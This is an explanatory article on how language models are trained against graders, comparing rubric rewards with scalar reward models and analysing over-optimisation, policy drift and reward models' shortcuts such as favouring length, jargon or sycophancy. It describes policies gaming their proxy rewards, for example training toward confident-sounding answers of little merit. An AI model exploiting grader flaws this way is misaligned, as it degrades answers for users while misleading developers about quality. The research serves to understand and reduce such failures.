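# Explicit grading criteria and learned scalar rewards on off-policy responses

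## What are grading criteria, scalar reward models and off-policy responses?

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further against an automatic grader. The grader takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, and a training algorithm changes the model so that its later responses get higher rewards. One common grader is the scalar reward model, a neural network trained on many choices between pairs of responses to give each new response a single number. Another is the rubric, a written list of criteria, such as "states that the capital of Canada is Ottawa", that a second language model checks one by one. Scalar reward models often go wrong on responses unlike those they were trained on. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that rubrics avoid this weakness by design.

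### Training against a grader

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt and draws one response each time it runs. In reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and reward, this distribution is called the policy. In each round of training, several responses to a prompt are sampled from the policy. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses sixteen in its experiments. The grader scores the responses, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable and the low-scoring ones less probable.

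The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model to imitate example answers. They then sample pairs of responses from that model, ask people which response in each pair they prefer, and train a reward model on the choices. Finally, they train the fine-tuned model with reinforcement learning, using the reward model to grade its responses.

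Left to itself, the last step would push the policy towards whatever the grader scores highest, however odd. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the algorithm tries to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

In this formula, x is a prompt, y is a response from the policy π, r is the reward, and E is an average over prompts and responses. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from the starting model π₀. It is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under π to its probability under π₀, averaged over responses written by π. β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from π₀.

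A divergence penalty limits how far a policy moves from the starting model, but the policy can still move a long way for a modest gain in reward. Suppose the starting model writes a certain response once in a thousand tries, and the trained policy writes it half the time, with the probabilities of all other responses scaled down in proportion. The divergence is then about 2.8. With β at 0.01, the value that Zhang and colleagues used, the penalty is about 0.03. If that response earns a reward of 1 and the others average 0.5, the change raises the expected reward by about 0.25, well above the penalty.

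Ackermann and colleagues describe the penalty as a way to keep the policy close to the responses on which the reward model was trained, where its scores are most reliable. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, added it for another reason, to keep their model from collapsing into a single high-reward answer. The movement that remains despite the penalty is called policy drift. Drift matters because the reward is only a proxy for the quality people want, and a policy can drift until the reward still rises while quality falls, a stage researchers call over-optimisation.

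### One learned number, or a list of checks

A scalar reward model is usually a language model with an extra output layer that produces a number. It is trained on pairs of responses to score the preferred response higher than the rejected one. Training usually assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding the same constant to every score therefore doesn't change the predicted preferences, as *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) points out, so a score of 2.3 means little without another score to compare it with. The score also doesn't show which qualities of the response, such as a correct diagnosis or a tidy layout, contributed to it, or how much.

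A rubric is an explicit standard for judging responses. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), defines it by four properties: its criteria are written in natural language, they are explicitly organised, they divide quality into separate units, and an evaluator can verify each unit independently. In the form most relevant to training, a criterion is one statement about a response that is either met or not met. Good criteria are self-contained. In their instructions to the model that writes the rubrics, Zhang and colleagues reject "Mentions the capital city of Canada" and accept "Mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa", because an evaluator can check the second without already knowing the capital.

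The model that does the checking is the verifier. Write V(x, y, cᵢ) for its verdict on criterion cᵢ, with 1 for met and 0 for not met, and wᵢ for the weight of that criterion. The reward is the share of the total weight that the response collects:

r(x, y) = Σ wᵢ V(x, y, cᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

Here is how a rubric with three criteria might mark two responses to an invented prompt, "Why is the sky blue, and why does it redden at sunset?"

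| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that air scatters blue light more strongly than red | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| States that sunlight crosses more air at sunset | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Names the effect as Rayleigh scattering | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward | | 4/6 ≈ 0.67 | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 |

It is easy to see that Response B wins because it answers the second half of the question. Suppose a third response had the same content as A, but with headings, a friendly opening and twice the length. If the verifier works correctly, this response also gets 0.67, because none of the criteria cover those features. A scalar reward model might well score the two differently. The example also shows two limitations of the criteria. These weights allow only seven different rewards, from 0 to 1 in steps of a sixth, so responses of quite different quality will often tie. And a response that meets all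 three criteria gets full marks even if it adds a false claim, such as that the sky on Mars is green.

Both graders produce a single number, although only one of them is called "scalar". Chen and colleagues write that rubric rewards preserve feedback on each dimension, while scalar rewards collapse it. With the formula above, that feedback is preserved only for a person who reads the marks, because the policy in training receives only r.

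Projects also differ in how they weight the criteria and combine them into a score. Zhang and colleagues had a language model assign weights from 1 to 3. Gunjal and colleagues labelled each criterion and gave "Essential" ones a weight of 1.0, "Important" ones 0.7 and "Optional" ones 0.3, with 0.9 for "Pitfall" criteria, which a response meets by avoiding a common error. They also tried implicit aggregation, in which a judge model reads the whole rubric along with the response and returns one overall rating from 1 to 10. Both methods are called rubric rewards, but arguments that rest on separate yes-or-no checks apply less well to implicit aggregation because it relies on a holistic judgement.

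Written criteria entered this kind of training some years before the word "rubric" became common. In 2022, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind divided good dialogue into 23 short rules for an agent named Sparrow and asked raters about one rule at a time. A classifier learned to predict the raters' verdicts, and the reward combined its output with a preference score. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic replaced human labels for harmlessness with a model's comparisons of responses under about ten written principles. They then trained a preference model on those comparisons, so the principles shaped the data, but a scalar reward model did the grading. Go and colleagues broke preference into 13 features, such as factuality and readability, had a prompted language model score each one, and combined the scores by logistic regression. They argued that choosing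 the features in advance would leave a policy less to exploit. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), from OpenAI, moved closer to today's form by having a grader model judge whether propositions were true or false, for example that a response contains judgmental language about the user's request. These systems all used criteria shared across prompts. Criteria written for each prompt came into use as a training reward in 2025. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) extracted a checklist (a rubric of yes-or-no questions) from each instruction, and Gunjal and colleagues had language models write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt with access to a reference answer.

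### Two meanings of "off-policy"

In reinforcement learning, "off-policy" describes data that the current policy did not produce. Researchers who study graders use the term for two situations, often without specifying which one they mean.

In the first, the responses used to *build* the grader come from another model. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a fairly small open model, but refined their rubrics using example responses from other systems. Some rubrics drew on the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others on a pool of sixteen frontier models. They used these models because Qwen3-8B-Base almost never writes a response good enough to show what excellence looks like.

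In the second, the responses being graded differ from those used to build or check the grader. This can happen because another model wrote them, as when a developer applies a grader that worked on one model's output to a different model. It can also happen with only one model. Ackermann and colleagues study this case, in which the reward model learns from the starting model's own responses, the policy drifts during training, and the scores become less accurate on what the policy now writes. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for agents in general, already used the term this way when it called for a reward model that is accurate off-policy, on states the agent has never visited.

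*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) covers both situations in one sentence, which describes a reward model that learns from "off-policy preferences" (the source of the training data) and over time becomes inaccurate on the current policy's responses (drift).

The two situations overlap but are not the same. A reward model trained on the starting model's responses is on-policy in the first sense, but the responses it scores become off-policy in the second sense as soon as the policy changes. A rubric based on Gemini's responses is off-policy in the first sense from the start. How far it is off-policy in the second sense depends on the distance between Gemini's responses and the policy's, which training could shrink as easily as widen. A KL penalty that keeps the policy near the starting model also keeps it near the data of a reward model built on that starting model,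 but not near the data of a grader built on the output of another, stronger system.

Unfamiliar responses can affect two parts of a rubric-based reward, the criteria and the verifier that applies them. Criteria drawn from a comparison of particular responses may miss faults that those responses did not have. The verifier is typically a general-purpose language model that never trained on the rubric's example responses, but its accuracy was measured on some set of responses and may not carry over if the policy later writes quite different ones. A scalar reward model has no such division, because the same learned parameters hold the standard and apply it.

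Evidence about one meaning is therefore not evidence about the other. If rubrics written from Gemini's responses train a small model well for a few hundred steps, that is a good sign that using another model's responses did not harm the criteria. But the verifier might still mark incorrectly after a much longer run, when the policy has found stranger ways to collect points. Similarly, if a rubric correctly ranks responses from ten models that its writer never saw, that is evidence about the second meaning, though only for responses that nobody optimised against the rubric. It does not show that criteria drawn from a stronger model's responses are free of that model's habits.

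Gunjal and colleagues call their training "on-policy" because the responses they score in each round come from the current policy. Here the term describes the training algorithm, so a run can be on-policy in this sense even if its grader is off-policy in both of the senses above.

### The claim about rubrics

Zhang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) argue that rubric-based rewards will generalise well off-policy because they are "insensitive to irrelevant aspects of the responses by design". This claim directly follows their account of building rubrics from stronger models' responses, so it most naturally concerns the first meaning of "off-policy". But the paper's larger aim is to reduce over-optimisation, which sets in as the policy drifts, and for that the claim must also hold in the second meaning.

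"By design" is an argument from structure that assumes the criteria name only things that matter to quality and the verifier responds only to what the criteria name. If both assumptions hold, a change of tone or layout cannot change the reward. But a criterion may name something superficial, or a verifier may mark a criterion as met because the response sounds confident.

Even if both premises hold, a grader can ignore irrelevant features and still be inaccurate. Under the rubric above, the remark about a green Martian sky lost no points because no criterion covered it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction that keeps out another model's quirks may also leave the rubric unable to distinguish an excellent response from a merely great one. This is the most serious difficulty for them because, in their theory, almost all the damage from a faulty grader comes from errors in grading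 the best responses.

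## Why must a grader be right about responses the policy rarely gives?

A response that the starting model almost never writes can become the trained policy's usual answer. Because the response is so rare at first, misgrading it has almost no effect on a grader's accuracy over ordinary samples. A grader can therefore pass every test on the starting model's output and still train the policy to give bad responses.

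### How over-optimisation looks when measured

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the classic measurements of quality falling while the reward rises. Collecting enough human judgements to see this would be too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

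They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n has a known divergence from the starting policy, ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

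Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and between proxies. In both curves, a sets the early gain and b the later loss. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a/2b and returns to the starting policy's score of zero at d = a/b. Gao and colleagues chose this form after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the scores up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so they do not expect it to hold close to the starting policy.

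One of their examples shows the effect on a single question, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge". Out of 100, it was a remark about a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results on single questions are erratic, though, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions. Out of 30,000 responses to this question, the one with the highest proxy score was an answer about a pothole, which had a higher gold score than the sponge.

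Larger proxies had a smaller b and so lost less. Increasing the policy from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters made surprisingly little difference, and the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. It only made the policy stop moving sooner, much as ending the run early would have, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says more generally that a KL penalty limits the damage from a faulty proxy without repairing the proxy, and adds that some recent large training runs use no explicit penalty.

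Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in the gold score to responses outside the proxy's training distribution. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random noise wouldn't produce a decline if the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Selecting for a higher proxy score would then still raise the expected gold score, but by less than the proxy score rose.

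The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs and found that the curve from reinforcement learning also fitted their win rates, as judged by GPT-4.

### From the training objective to the top of the scale

These curves describe the decline without identifying which of the grader's errors cause it. Zhang and colleagues approach that question by working out where training would end if it reached the exact optimum of its objective, the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. For one prompt, the optimum is

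π_r(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Let Z be the average of exp(r/β) over the starting policy's responses. The objective equals β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π_r). Only the last term depends on π, and it reaches its maximum, zero, exactly when π = π_r.

Training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. With β = 0.1, the factor for a response that scores 1.0 is e⁵ (about 148) times the factor for one that scores 0.5.

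Now let r* be a response's true quality and r its proxy reward, and suppose that a function f turns one into the other, so that r = f(r*). Let R be the true quality of a random response from the starting policy. Zhang and colleagues' Proposition 1 gives the average true quality after training, which is just the starting average reweighted by the exponential factor:

E[R · exp(f(R)/β)] / E[exp(f(R)/β)]

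Their Theorem 1 adds two assumptions. The first is that R is spread uniformly between 0 and 1. This is natural if quality means rank, so that a response of quality 0.9 beats 90% of what the starting policy writes. The trained policy's average quality is then its win rate, the chance that one of its responses beats one from the starting policy. The second assumption is that the proxy rewards are also uniform between 0 and 1, so a faulty grader can put responses in the wrong order but can't bunch their scores together or spread them out.

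Under these assumptions the KL divergence is the same for every f, because it depends only on how the proxy rewards are distributed. For 1/β of 10 or more it is very close to ln(1/β) − 1. The win rate is

∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)]

Here u is a proxy reward, f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of the responses that receive it, and e^(u/β) is the weight training gives them. So at any given β, all graders move the policy equally far and differ only in how much this improves the quality of its responses.

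Zhang and colleagues plot the consequences as curves. The win rates below come from evaluating the formula at three values of 1/β and are not taken from their paper. A higher 1/β means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation.

| Grader | 1/β = 10 (KL 1.30) | 1/β = 20 (KL 2.00) | 1/β = 50 (KL 2.91) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct everywhere | 0.900 | 0.950 | 0.980 |
| Reverses the order of the bottom tenth | 0.900 | 0.950 | 0.980 |
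| Reverses the order of the top tenth | 0.890 | 0.923 | 0.919 |
| Correct on the top tenth, reverses the other nine tenths | 0.642 | 0.842 | 0.974 |

At 1/β = 10, reversing the top tenth lowers the win rate by about 0.010, while reversing the bottom tenth lowers it by about 0.000001. The errors differ only in that the top one is 0.9 higher on the scale, which multiplies its weight by e⁹, or about 8,100.

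When the grader ranks the top tenth of responses in reverse order, the win rate rises to about 0.925 near 1/β = 27 and then falls towards 0.90, because the response the grader scores highest beats only 90% of the starting policy's output. The proxy reward rises throughout, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. At β = 0.01, the setting in Zhang and colleagues' training runs, the formula gives 0.990 for the correct grader and 0.910 for the reversed one, though a real run may stop well short of the optimum.

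The last row of the table shows that the top matters most only when optimisation is strong enough. Under light optimisation, a grader that is wrong about nine tenths of responses does far worse than one that is wrong about the best tenth, because a lightly trained policy still writes many middling responses. It catches up only when 1/β is almost 30. With a correct grader, about 63% of the policy's output comes from the starting policy's top tenth at 1/β = 10, and 99% does at 1/β = 50.

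### The missing examples

Under hard optimisation, the grader has to be accurate where its developer has the fewest examples. At 1/β = 50, a policy optimised against a correct grader draws half its responses from the best 1.4% of what the starting policy writes. If the developer samples random pairs from the starting policy, both responses will be in that top 1.4% about once in 5,200 pairs. The other pairs mostly show how ordinary responses differ.

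Collecting more pairs helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the quality that M comparisons can buy. The comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and a policy that knows nothing about any others can't be expected to do better than the best of those. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the gain over the starting policy is at most

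σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the allowed KL divergence and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. When data is the limiting factor, doubling this ceiling takes roughly the fourth power of the original number of comparisons.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label between 600 and 300,000 pairs, and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. They scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that selection by the proxy could reach. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, while a straight line in M explained only 57.1%. A curve in ln M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the steeply diminishing returns are better established than the exact formula. These experiments selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model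 and didn't train a policy.

The ceiling depends on the assumption that nobody knows how good the responses are when choosing which pairs to compare. Taking responses from a stronger model breaks that assumption and helps the developer, because the comparisons can start with responses that the starting policy rarely gives. However, the grader may instead learn features of the stronger model's responses that are unrelated to quality.

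### Where the theorem stops

Zhang and colleagues place the critical errors among responses of high true quality, but the exponential weight in their formula attaches to the proxy reward. The distinction makes no difference when a grader shuffles responses within the top tenth, because they score highly either way. It matters when a grader orders 98% of responses perfectly but scores the worst 2% above the rest. This grader satisfies every assumption of Theorem 1, and the win rate is 0.739 for 1/β = 10, 0.640 for 20 and 0.368 for 50. Since the starting policy would score 0.5 against itself, training at 1/β = 50 makes the policy worse, even though the grader misplaces only the worst 2% of responses.

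*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with the same structure. The starting model usually gives one of two responses, with acceptability 0.9 and 0.6, but 2% of the time it gives a third with acceptability 0.4. A spurious component in the reward makes the third response score highest. The reward still correlates positively with acceptability over the starting model's output, but optimisation moves probability onto the rare, bad response.

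Zhang and colleagues also conclude that ranking the best responses correctly is enough for good training. That holds in their examples because the best responses keep their exact scores, so no bad response can score among them. A grader therefore has to tell excellent responses from great ones and keep poor responses from scoring as high as either. For rubrics these can be separate problems, since a criterion that distinguishes two excellent medical answers may not stop a bad answer from earning the same points.

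The theorem makes the proxy reward a function of true quality alone, so two equally good responses must get equal scores. It therefore doesn't cover a grader that prefers the more confident of two equally good answers, though sensitivity to style is the fault that rubrics are supposed to avoid. The formula can easily be extended to such graders by replacing f⁻¹(u) with the average true quality of all responses that score u, and the derivation still works as long as the proxy rewards remain uniform. For example, suppose a tenth of responses at every level of quality sound confident, and a grader ranks these above all the others, in an order unrelated to quality, and ranks the rest correctly. The win rate is 0.643 at 1/β = 10 but falls to 0.503 at 1/β = 50, where the policy sounds confident and is hardly better than before training.

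Rubrics break the assumption of uniform rewards because many responses tie. If a rubric gives full marks to the top tenth of responses and orders the rest correctly, then as the penalty shrinks, the policy settles on the top tenth and has no reason to prefer one response there to another. The win rate approaches 0.95, and the divergence stops growing at ln 10, or about 2.30. A correct grader would reach 0.963 at that divergence. The ties therefore lower the win rate slightly but don't make it fall as the penalty shrinks, whereas reversing the order of the same tenth does. Zhang and colleagues count a tie as an error when they test their rubrics, so their accuracy figures don't distinguish ties from reversals.

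*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) discusses proxies whose scores have heavy tails, meaning that enormous values are rare but not rare enough to ignore. With such a proxy, the reward can grow without limit while the KL divergence stays small, a failure known as catastrophic Goodhart. A typical rubric avoids this failure because its score can't exceed 1. A scalar reward model also avoids it if its developer caps the output.

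### Does it prove that scalar reward models fail?

The survey by Chen and colleagues cites this theory as proof that scalar reward models cannot reliably distinguish excellent responses from good ones. It combines the theory with a result it credits to Gupta and colleagues, and concludes that scalar rewards fail in practice because "they must fail in theory".

The theorem does not imply that scalar reward models make more errors than rubrics, because it assumes nothing about how scalar reward models learn. It describes how a grader's errors affect the win rate. Its r can be any number attached to a response, whether a neural network produced it in one step or a verifier produced it by adding up criteria. If a scalar reward model ordered the top responses correctly and kept bad ones out of the top, the formula would give a win rate close to the optimum. If a rubric reversed the order of the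 top tenth, the win rate would fall as much as it would with any other grader that made the same error.

The other result fits the survey's conclusion even less well, because it is a limit on rubrics. Chen and colleagues state that for any rubric with a finite, fixed set of criteria, there is some true reward function that the rubric completely fails to capture. The survey cites the same work in an earlier chapter to show that fixed rubrics struggle to approximate complex reward functions.

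Zhang and colleagues' case for rubrics also depends on the claims that scalar reward models trained on a stronger model's responses tend to learn superficial features, and that rubrics written from the same responses do not. They treat both claims as questions for experiment, and say it is still unclear whether, and how, rubric rewards reduce over-optimisation. Their results give no reason to assume that rubrics are accurate among the best responses. Even their best rubrics ordered fewer than half of the pairs from a strong model correctly, with ties counted as errors. In long runs, refining the rubrics delayed over-optimisation but did not prevent it.

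## Why do scalar reward models misjudge unfamiliar responses?

A scalar reward model learns from labels that record which of two responses won, without the reason. Training lowers the Bradley-Terry loss, which for a single pair is

−log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one, and large when the order is wrong. The model can lower the loss by rewarding any feature that is more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones, whether or not that feature made the responses better.

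### What the labels leave open

Suppose a reward model uses only two features of a response, each in arbitrary units:

score = 1.0 · content + 0.5 · length

A response with content 2 and length 1 scores 2.5, while a response with content 1 and length 4 scores 3.0. The model therefore ranks the longer response higher, even though it has half the content.

Training can produce these weights even if the raters care only about content. Suppose one response in every training pair has one more unit of content and one more unit of length than the other, and the raters choose it 82% of the time. The loss then depends only on the sum of the two weights, and it is lowest when they add up to about 1.5. Weights of 1.0 on content and 0.5 on length fit the pairs exactly as well as 1.5 and 0, which would give the two earlier responses scores of 3.0 and 1.5. Another million pairs of the same kind wouldn't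 show which weights are right. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that preference data leave the reward underdetermined at any sample size, so a spurious feature can look just like one that matters.

Language models that write a critique of two responses before choosing one have a related problem. Because there are only two possible answers, they can often choose correctly for the wrong reason. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared such critiques with human ones and found that 20–30% of the correct choices came with flawed critiques, even in leading models.

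### When the training responses are all alike

The problem takes a different form when all the training responses come from one polished model, because its answers may all have similar lengths and the same headings. If the two lengths in a pair differ by only 0.1 units, raising the length weight from 0 to 0.5 changes the difference in scores by 0.05 and the predicted probability by about one percentage point at most, so the pairs provide almost no evidence against the wrong weight.

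When the reward model grades a policy whose responses vary in length from 1 to 4, the same wrong weight shifts their scores by up to 1.5, which is more than a unit of content is worth. The reward model can be badly wrong on these responses even if it is accurate on the polished model's.

More pairs do help here, but the number needed may be very large. Suppose differences in length are unrelated to differences in content. Estimating the length weight with a standard error of 0.1 then takes at least 40,000 pairs if the lengths differ by 0.1, but could take as few as 45 if they differ by 3. The minimum number of pairs is inversely proportional to the square of the length difference.

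A weight that the data barely constrain may still be right. Its value depends largely on the network that training started from, which for reward models is usually a language model with its own associations.

Pairing the polished model's responses with a weaker model's adds the missing variation but brings back the first problem, because every habit of the polished model now correlates with winning. Zhang and colleagues examine this risk by training a scalar reward model on Gemini's responses.

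### Shortcuts in trained reward models

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured how far reward models rely on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature. They paired this rewrite with a second one that removed the exaggeration, so both answers in each pair had been rewritten. They then compared the majority choice of three human judges with the choices of four scalar reward models.

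For jargon and vagueness, the reward models ranked more than half of the pairs differently from the human majority, which is worse than chance. A strong preference for a surface feature is not always an error, however. The models scored the list higher in 89.5% of pairs, and people usually preferred it too, so the two rankings differed only about 15% of the time.

All four reward models had trained on the same collection of preference pairs. In a sample of 2,500 of those pairs, raters chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one response used it, and the response with a list 65.5% of the time when only one had a list. On the rewritten pairs, having more of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the choices of a strong reward model. These results suggest, but don't prove, that reward models exaggerate slight imbalances in their data.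 Three commercial language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges also departed from human choices, most of all on length and vagueness, so this collection is unlikely to be the whole cause.

The same feature can also raise scores in one setting and lower them in another. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes reward models that often favour long responses regardless of helpfulness, and lists paragraph breaks, bold type and exclamation marks as other possible sources of bias. But in mathematical reasoning, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that standard reward models had a pronounced preference for shorter responses. A correction that always subtracts points for length would strengthen the preference for short responses there.

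*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven leading scalar reward models keep their ranking of two responses when the wording or format changes. It applied 28 kinds of rewrite to an existing benchmark, each designed to preserve the meaning or at least the correct ranking. The clearest example of a shortcut came from the mathematics questions, where every correct solution in the original benchmark put its answer in a typeset box and every incorrect one put it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats could reduce a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

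Of the seven reward models, the most accurate on the original benchmark lost first place under 18 of the 28 rewrites. Some of these rewrites are harsh, though, such as encoding the prompt in a simple cipher or adding the comment "bad" to every line of correct code. In a standard reward model that Wu and colleagues trained, paraphrasing lowered accuracy on ordinary chat by 5.0 percentage points, while the other rewrites lowered it by 15.9 on average. The 5.0-point drop is probably the better guide to early training, because a drifting policy is more likely to reword its answers than to encode them, but optimisation can make even a rare weakness matter later.

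### Reward models from a different lineage

All these tests use fixed sets of responses. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) also trained policies, and found that a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark can poorly predict how useful it is in training. They used 17 reward models to train the same starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They measured each trained policy's average score on nine tasks, where the starting policy scored 54.1.

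For comparison, Malik and colleagues had each reward model pick the best of 16 responses from the unchanged starting policy. Three of the 17 were deliberately poor models that had learned from reversed labels. The results for the other 14 were:

| Network the reward model started from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 score | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B, the policy's own lineage (9 models) | Tulu pairs, with or without Skywork pairs | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
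| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (3 models) | Tulu pairs, with or without Skywork pairs | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT (2 models) | Skywork pairs only | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so scores can only be compared within a column. The reward models based on Llama had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among the starting policy's responses, but training with them produced the weakest policies of the three groups. Malik and colleagues call these models "off-policy", but here the term refers to the network the reward model started from, not the source of any responses. One of the three Llama-based models learned from the same Tulu pairs as six of the Tulu-based models. Training with it gave a score of 56.4, while the other six gave 59.5 to 60.7, so the source of the training responses cannot explain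 the gap.

Policy drift might explain these errors. Choosing the best of 16 responses limits the KL divergence from the starting policy to about 1.8, while PPO can move the policy further, towards responses that a Llama-based reward model may grade less accurately. In a separate test with 977 prompts and responses from eight models, Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour the output of their own base model or its relatives.

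The scale of the scores might also explain the gap. Best-of-16 uses only the order of the scores, but PPO also uses the differences between them. As Lamparth and colleagues note, multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. Two reward models that rank all responses identically can therefore produce different policies. Malik and colleagues repeated the Llama-based runs with β at 0.0325 instead of 0.05 and still found the gap, so a small mismatch in scale is an unlikely cause, but a large one is still possible.

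The two models in the bottom row share the policy's lineage but were trained only on Skywork pairs. Malik and colleagues attribute these models' weaker results to training prompts that differed from those used in PPO. The responses may also have mattered, because the Tulu data include some from the policy's starting model. The evidence for a lineage effect is suggestive but limited, since each mismatched group has only two or three models.

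### Better training with the same kind of output

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, give the strongest evidence that scalar reward models don't have to depend so heavily on style. They gathered 40 million preference pairs, kept 26 million after checking, and trained eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters using only the Bradley-Terry loss. They tested the models on RM-Bench, which pairs a better response with a worse one and varies the style of both. In its "hard" condition, the worse response has the more elaborate style. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

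| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 (earlier version) | 70.5 | 74.2 | 49.3 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

The first and last rows both show scalar reward models built on 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The obvious difference between them is the training data, though the training settings may differ too. The earlier Skywork collection had about 80,000 pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues' four reward models were all trained on that earlier collection, so their results may overstate the biases of newer models.

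The starting network also matters here. The last two models in the table are the same size and learned from the same 26 million pairs, but their accuracy in the hard condition differs by 16 points. The smallest model, also trained on those pairs, is barely better than chance.

In a test on an early version of the collection, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the model Liu and colleagues had started with. This is as expected from the example with content and length, since pairs that repeat the same imbalance cannot correct it. Adding checked pairs kept raising the average score, and a model trained on about 290,000 of them beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

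More varied training data also helps. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on Tulu pairs, on Skywork pairs, and on both together. The combination had the best average score for every base model on which they tried all three. With Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, it scored 73.3, compared with 63.7 and 64.5 for the separate collections.

Written criteria also contributed to the success of Skywork-Reward-V2. Liu and colleagues started from a reward model with an average score of 71.0 and compared three ways for people to check the labels. The retrained model gained 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, 1.1 when they also had notes on the qualities the user wanted and a guideline for judging that pair, and 3.2 when they could also use search engines and other tools. A guideline for a particular pair is much like a rubric, so explicit criteria can improve a scalar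 reward model through its labels, even though the finished model never receives the criteria.

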